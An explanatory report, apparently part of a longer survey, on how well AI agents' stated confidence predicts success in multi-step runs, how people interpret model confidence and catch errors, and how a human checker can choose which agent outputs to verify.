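The step ratings are the same in all four rows, so nobody could work out the chance of success from them alone. In the first three rows, the ratings are perfectly calibrated, yet the chance of success ranges from 0.60 to 0.95. In the last row, the ratings are wrong.

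Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a coin. Two steps each succeed half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both. If one toss decides both steps in the same way, they both succeed half the time. If heads makes the first succeed and tails the second, they never both succeed. Multiplying gives 0.25, which is wrong in both cases. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

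chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.95 and a correlation of 1, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95, as in the leave example.

Multiplication does work if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. In the leave example, that is 0.95 for the first employee and 1 for the other nine. But an agent that rates its current step usually doesn't know whether the earlier ones succeeded. The rule also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often retry a search or correct a file.

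Few studies have measured how strongly steps depend on each other. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that both models they tested were more likely to succeed at a step when they had succeeded at the earlier ones. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the success rate of the whole run. In a separate test with chains of questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions.

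The experiments also included runs of up to 50 steps by four models. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

A model may also fail to express doubt about a bad premise even when the problem is detectable from its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) planted errors in the material that five models were reasoning from. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the models' activations, detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. Stated confidence effectively sorted answers into two groups with indistinguishable error rates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy with a planted error to 1.2%.

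The probe couldn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer, so it would show a checker where something was wrong but not how much it mattered. It might also do less well with outdated premises, because an outdated fact may agree with everything the model has learned or read, while a planted error can conflict with some of it.

### Ratings from a run in progress

Even if step ratings can't be multiplied together, a low rating halfway through could still be a warning. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents that search the web and read pages. Five open models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, tried each of 646 questions eight times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every search or page visit. The questions came from three benchmarks, two that require long web searches, one in English and one in Chinese, and a third with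 expert-level academic questions.

By the last step, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on token probabilities had an average above 0.60. Even after 90% of the steps, all five were below 0.70. Combining the five measures didn't help.

Stated confidence was also much too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence was 65% and the ECE was 0.34. Both errors almost exactly equal the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if the ratings were too high at practically every level, so no range of ratings could be taken at face value.

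The wording of the question explains some of this gap, because none of the study's three prompts directly asked whether the task would succeed. The main prompt asked how likely the next action was to find useful information. A search can be very useful in a run that later fails, so a rating of 77% isn't necessarily overconfident. The other two prompts, tested with one model, asked whether the agent's current path would lead to the right answer. Those ratings also predicted success only weakly until near the end, but an agent could correctly give its current path poor odds, try another and succeed.

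Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal mainly to changes of direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It tried several searches, and its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps. It then opened an article about Francis L. Bartels, the right man, and finished two steps later with 95% confidence. A person who stopped the run at the fourth step because of low confidence would have prevented the agent from reaching the correct answer.

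A program that searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one such change in 87% of runs on the English search benchmark, with an average of 8.5 per run. It missed about a quarter of the changes that people marked by hand, so the true number is probably higher.

For one model on that benchmark, the researchers grouped questions by difficulty and compared confidence just before the last change of direction with confidence five steps after it. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium-difficulty questions and by at least 0.20 on easy and hard ones. But steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, so this comparison can't fully separate the two explanations. A person watching the run also can't know which change will be the last.

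Halfway ratings were more useful in programming. On tasks in a computer terminal, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the midpoint. Agents changed direction less often there, perhaps because it's harder to start over after altering files.

A second model may detect problems in a run earlier than the agent itself. In a small experiment, GLM-5.1 checked unfinished runs of the older GLM-4.7 for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. The table shows how well each sign predicted the run's outcome.

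| Share of the run completed | AUROC of the agent's stated confidence | AUROC of the second model's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

This result covers only one pair of models and one benchmark, and 0.68 is a modest score. But the second model used the agent's actions rather than its stated confidence, and a person reviewing a run could do the same.

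For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. Flagging runs with final confidence below 0.8 identified 46% of failures, and 95% of the flagged runs had failed. Raising the threshold to 0.9 identified 76% of failures, but the share of flagged runs that had failed fell to 88%. Halfway through, the 0.9 threshold flagged nearly every run, so flagged runs were hardly more likely to fail than runs overall. Restarting also gave higher accuracy than interrupting agents partway through, for a similar number of steps.

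This advice suits agents that only read, but waiting until the last step is too late for an agent that deletes emails. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can have the same risk of failure but need different treatment. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while sending an email to the wrong person may not be. They suggest comparing the expected results of intervening and of letting the agent continue. This is another reason to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, even if the agent is confident.

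The agents in this study kept their full history, so the study doesn't show what happens to confidence after compaction removes part of that history.

### Training confidence on how tasks turn out

Some methods may give better estimates than asking an untrained agent how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) calculates 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, such as how confidence changed between steps and how much it varied within each one. A simple formula, fitted to a few hundred runs with known outcomes, turns these features into a probability of success. The table compares these probabilities with the agents' stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the expert-level questions that Li's team also used (HLE).

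| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, new method | AUROC, stated | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On HLE, the calibration error almost disappeared, but the method was barely better at telling good runs from bad ones. It seems to have learned mainly that agents usually fail on this benchmark. That is useful to know before relying on an agent's answer, but it doesn't help a checker much in choosing between two runs. The main results also come from finished runs, so they don't contradict the finding that early signals are weak.

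In October, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent to state the chance that its current run would succeed. Each step's confidence c earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. As with the similar rewards described earlier, an honest estimate scores highest on average. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two sets of text games, ALFWorld and TextWorld, and a simulated shop, WebShop.

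Hathidara also measured how well the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success without any confidence rating. Long runs may fail more often, so a rating that fell with every step could seem to predict failure even if it only tracked the step number. The table shows AUROCs for runs that the agent hadn't trained on.

| Environment | Stated confidence, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | Step number and length only | Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length |
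|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training clearly added something, because confidence still predicted success after the adjustment. But in two of the three environments, a program that ignored the agent's confidence did better. In one WebShop comparison, the untrained model scored near chance partly because it failed to follow the required format. It gave a readable rating in only 8% of cases, and each missing rating counted as 0.5.

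When the agent learned from its own live attempts in ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for the correct format. Most of the gain came from identifying difficult tasks. The agent's confidence ratings often identified, from the first step, the tasks it would fail, but they were much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such ratings could help a manager decide which tasks to give to a person, but they would rarely help a checker find the step that went wrong.

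Another October method, described in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), passes confidence between agents. The first agent answers part of a question and sends the second agent its answer, its supporting reasoning and a trained estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The second agent can build on the answer or search again. Without the estimate, two trained agents working in sequence averaged about 47% on three sets of questions, compared with 50% for a single trained agent, so passing work along can reduce accuracy. The paper reports that sending the estimate improved both accuracy and calibration. Hiding the estimate changed the second agent's decisions, which shows that the agent was using it.

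All three methods learn from tasks with known outcomes, so an outdated answer key would make their estimates too high for facts that have changed, as in the training described earlier.

### How people interpret a model's confidence

A good confidence estimate helps only if readers understand it, and most assistants don't show one, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 301 participants from the United States did this. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old. The researchers chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only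 50% to 63% of the time.

With ordinary explanations, the participants' estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore held useful information that the explanations didn't convey. On the exam questions, people also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Participants gave lower estimates when the opening phrase expressed less confidence. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the confidence phrase.

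The researchers then selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's token-based confidence. Among these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No group of participants saw only matched phrases, so this is a simulation, though a reasonable one.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. In the exam part, participants chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence didn't raise participants' accuracy either. Most of them didn't know enough to answer the questions, and a checker in that position needs a source to consult as well as a warning that the answer is doubtful.

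Phrases chosen to match a model's confidence will mislead readers when that confidence is misplaced. If a model is 95% confident in the name of a coach who has since left, the matching phrase is "I am sure". Readers who have learned to trust the wording would then be less likely to check an answer that is among those most in need of checking. The phrase should match the confidence that is justified given the age of the information.

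### Whether people catch errors in intermediate work

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one moral judgement about an image and a short description, along with a model's reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in the reasoning in most cases, and they asked each participant whether it contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how often people answered yes.

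| Reasoning | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A necessary step or fact left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People were worst at noticing omissions, the error most like missing context. The 39.4% detection rate partly reflects false alarms, since 15.5% reported an error even when there was none. Models doing the same task were also much worse at finding omissions than the other two errors, so a second model may miss many of the same omissions that people do. Omissions were also the most common error in six models' reasoning when no errors had been planted.

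Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39%. If half of readers would report an error when the wording was neutral, about 38% would report it when the wording was confident. The wording hardly changed how much people agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system, so asking users whether they trust a tool wouldn't show that its tone had made them less careful.

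Moral judgements often have no agreed answer, and each participant gave only one quick response. A professional who checks dates in contracts could do much better. But participants learned from the question that there might be an error, which ordinary users don't always consider.

The format of a model's reasoning also affects how well people check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, then planted errors in 42 of the solutions. Their 50 participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, participants more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and reported high trust in the reasoning but little willingness to verify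 it.

The planted errors in that study were wrong calculations and premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, so a careful reader could find them from the text alone. An outdated premise may not contradict anything in the text, so a reader could check every step of the reasoning and still miss it.

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which medical notes drafted by AI often left out important details, such as how long a patient's symptoms had lasted. It also reports that checking AI output can take as much time as the tools save. According to a March 2026 paper it cites, the main reason service workers didn't check AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors.

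### Choosing which outputs to check

Suppose an agent has produced 200 intermediate outputs and a person has time to check 40. The outputs fall into three groups, one of which is time-sensitive. The outputs in that group are as accurate as those in the earlier coach example, but the agent does not adjust its confidence for the time that has passed.

| Group | Outputs | Stated confidence | Correct | Expected errors | Expected errors per check |
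|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sensitive | 20 | 0.95 | 45% | 11 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 40 | 0.70 | 70% | 12 | 0.30 |
| Easy | 140 | 0.95 | 95% | 7 | 0.05 |
| All | 200 | 0.90 | 85% | 30 | 0.15 |

These ratings look well calibrated overall, with a mean confidence of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.85 and an ECE of only 0.05. If a checker reviews only the 40 hard outputs, because they have the lowest confidence, and catches every error in them, the checker will find 12 errors. That is twice the 6 expected from checking 40 outputs at random, but the checker will miss all 11 errors in the time-sensitive group.

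Checking all 20 time-sensitive outputs and 20 of the hard ones would find 17 errors, 11 in the first group and 6 in the second. The agent's confidence is still useful in this plan because it distinguishes the hard outputs from the easy ones, although it doesn't distinguish the easy outputs from the time-sensitive ones, which are also rated 0.95. If a program first reduced the time-sensitive ratings to 0.45, checking the outputs with the lowest confidence first would produce the better plan.

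Real checkers miss errors, and they may miss more of some kinds than others. This table shows how many errors each plan would find on average.

| Checker's detection rate | 40 hard outputs | 20 time-sensitive and 20 hard outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for both groups | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| 70% for both groups | 8.4 | 11.9 |
| 70% for hard, 20% for time-sensitive | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 70% for hard, 90% for time-sensitive | 8.4 | 14.1 |

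A lower detection rate for both groups reduces both totals but doesn't change which plan is better. The third row shows what might happen if the checker only reads the outputs. A former coach's name looks as plausible as the current one, so reading catches few of these errors, and checking the hard outputs becomes the better use of time. In the last row, the checker looks up each time-sensitive fact. With these numbers, the mixed plan is better whenever the detection rate for time-sensitive errors is more than 6/11 (about 55%) of the rate for errors in hard outputs.

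The time per check also matters, and the calculation assumes it is the same for every output. For a checker who catches every error, a time-sensitive output is worth checking first only if checking it takes less than about 1.8 times (0.55/0.30) as long as checking a hard one. Looking up a name or a price may well be quicker than redoing difficult reasoning, but confirming that no newer regulation exists could take much longer.

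Someone also has to identify the time-sensitive outputs, for example with the kind of classifier described earlier, which sorts questions by whether their answers can change. Suppose the classifier finds 16 of the 20 time-sensitive outputs and wrongly flags 14 easy ones. Checking these 30 would find about 9.5 errors, and using the other ten checks on hard outputs would find 3 more. The total of 12.5 is barely more than checking the lowest-confidence outputs would find, so the classifier has to be fairly accurate to be worth using.

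A shared source changes the calculation much more. If all 20 time-sensitive outputs depend on one document, and are otherwise right, checking that document once shows whether all 20 are right. There is a 55% chance that they are all wrong, so this check finds 11 errors on average. The other 39 checks would find an average of 11.7 errors among the hard outputs, for a total of nearly 23. The person can check the outputs this way only if they show which document they came from.

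All these totals give every error the same weight. If one output determines whether a payment goes out and another only affects the wording of a summary, the checker should weight each error by the harm it would cause.

### What each output should carry

An intermediate output is easier to check if it comes with its source, date and assumptions, and a note of anything missing. The reports in Fan and colleagues' system contain the subtask, the answer, the supporting reasoning and a confidence, but they have no separate fields for the date of the information or for missing inputs. A person needs both to find the errors discussed here.

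Suppose an agent is preparing a 2026 travel budget for 12 employees who use Germany's monthly transport pass, whose price an assistant got wrong in an earlier example. The agent finds a price of €49. A checker who sees only that number has no reason to doubt it, but a record like the invented example below would provide one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The pass costs €49 a month |
| Used for | Annual budget: 12 employees × 12 months × €49 = €7,056 |
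| Source | Transport operator's price list |
| Date of the information | March 2024 |
| Date of the search | 7 October 2026 |
| Assumption | The price has not changed since March 2024 |
| Missing | The search found no price list for 2026 |
| Confidence | 0.97 that the 2024 list gives €49; no estimate for today's price |

The checker can see at once what to look up. At the current price of €63, the budget should be €9,072, so the agent's figure is €2,016 too low. The two dates show that a recent search returned old information. The confidence entry states what 0.97 refers to, because next to "€49" it could otherwise look like confidence in today's price. The "used for" line shows which later figures need correcting.

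Ordinary software should fill in as much of the record as possible. The search program can log which page it opened and when, while a model asked to recall its source may invent one. If the page has no date, the entry should be "unknown" rather than the date of the search. A separate check of whether the documents are sufficient can supply the list of missing inputs. The agent should store the records outside its working history so that compaction doesn't remove them.

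The assumptions field is the hardest to fill, because a model may not detect its own assumptions. It helps to ask about specific kinds, such as the country, year and type of customer. If several outputs depend on the same assumption, they should all refer to a single entry for it, so that the checker can correct them together.

None of these studies tested whether such records help people catch errors, and they may not. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the tidier formats but were not encouraged by them to verify the content, and a neat table of sources could have the same effect. A company could test this by changing a date or deleting an input in some finished records, mixing them with correct ones, and giving them all to its usual checkers. The share of planted errors the checkers catch and the number of correct records they flag would also provide the detection rates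 needed to decide where they should spend their time.
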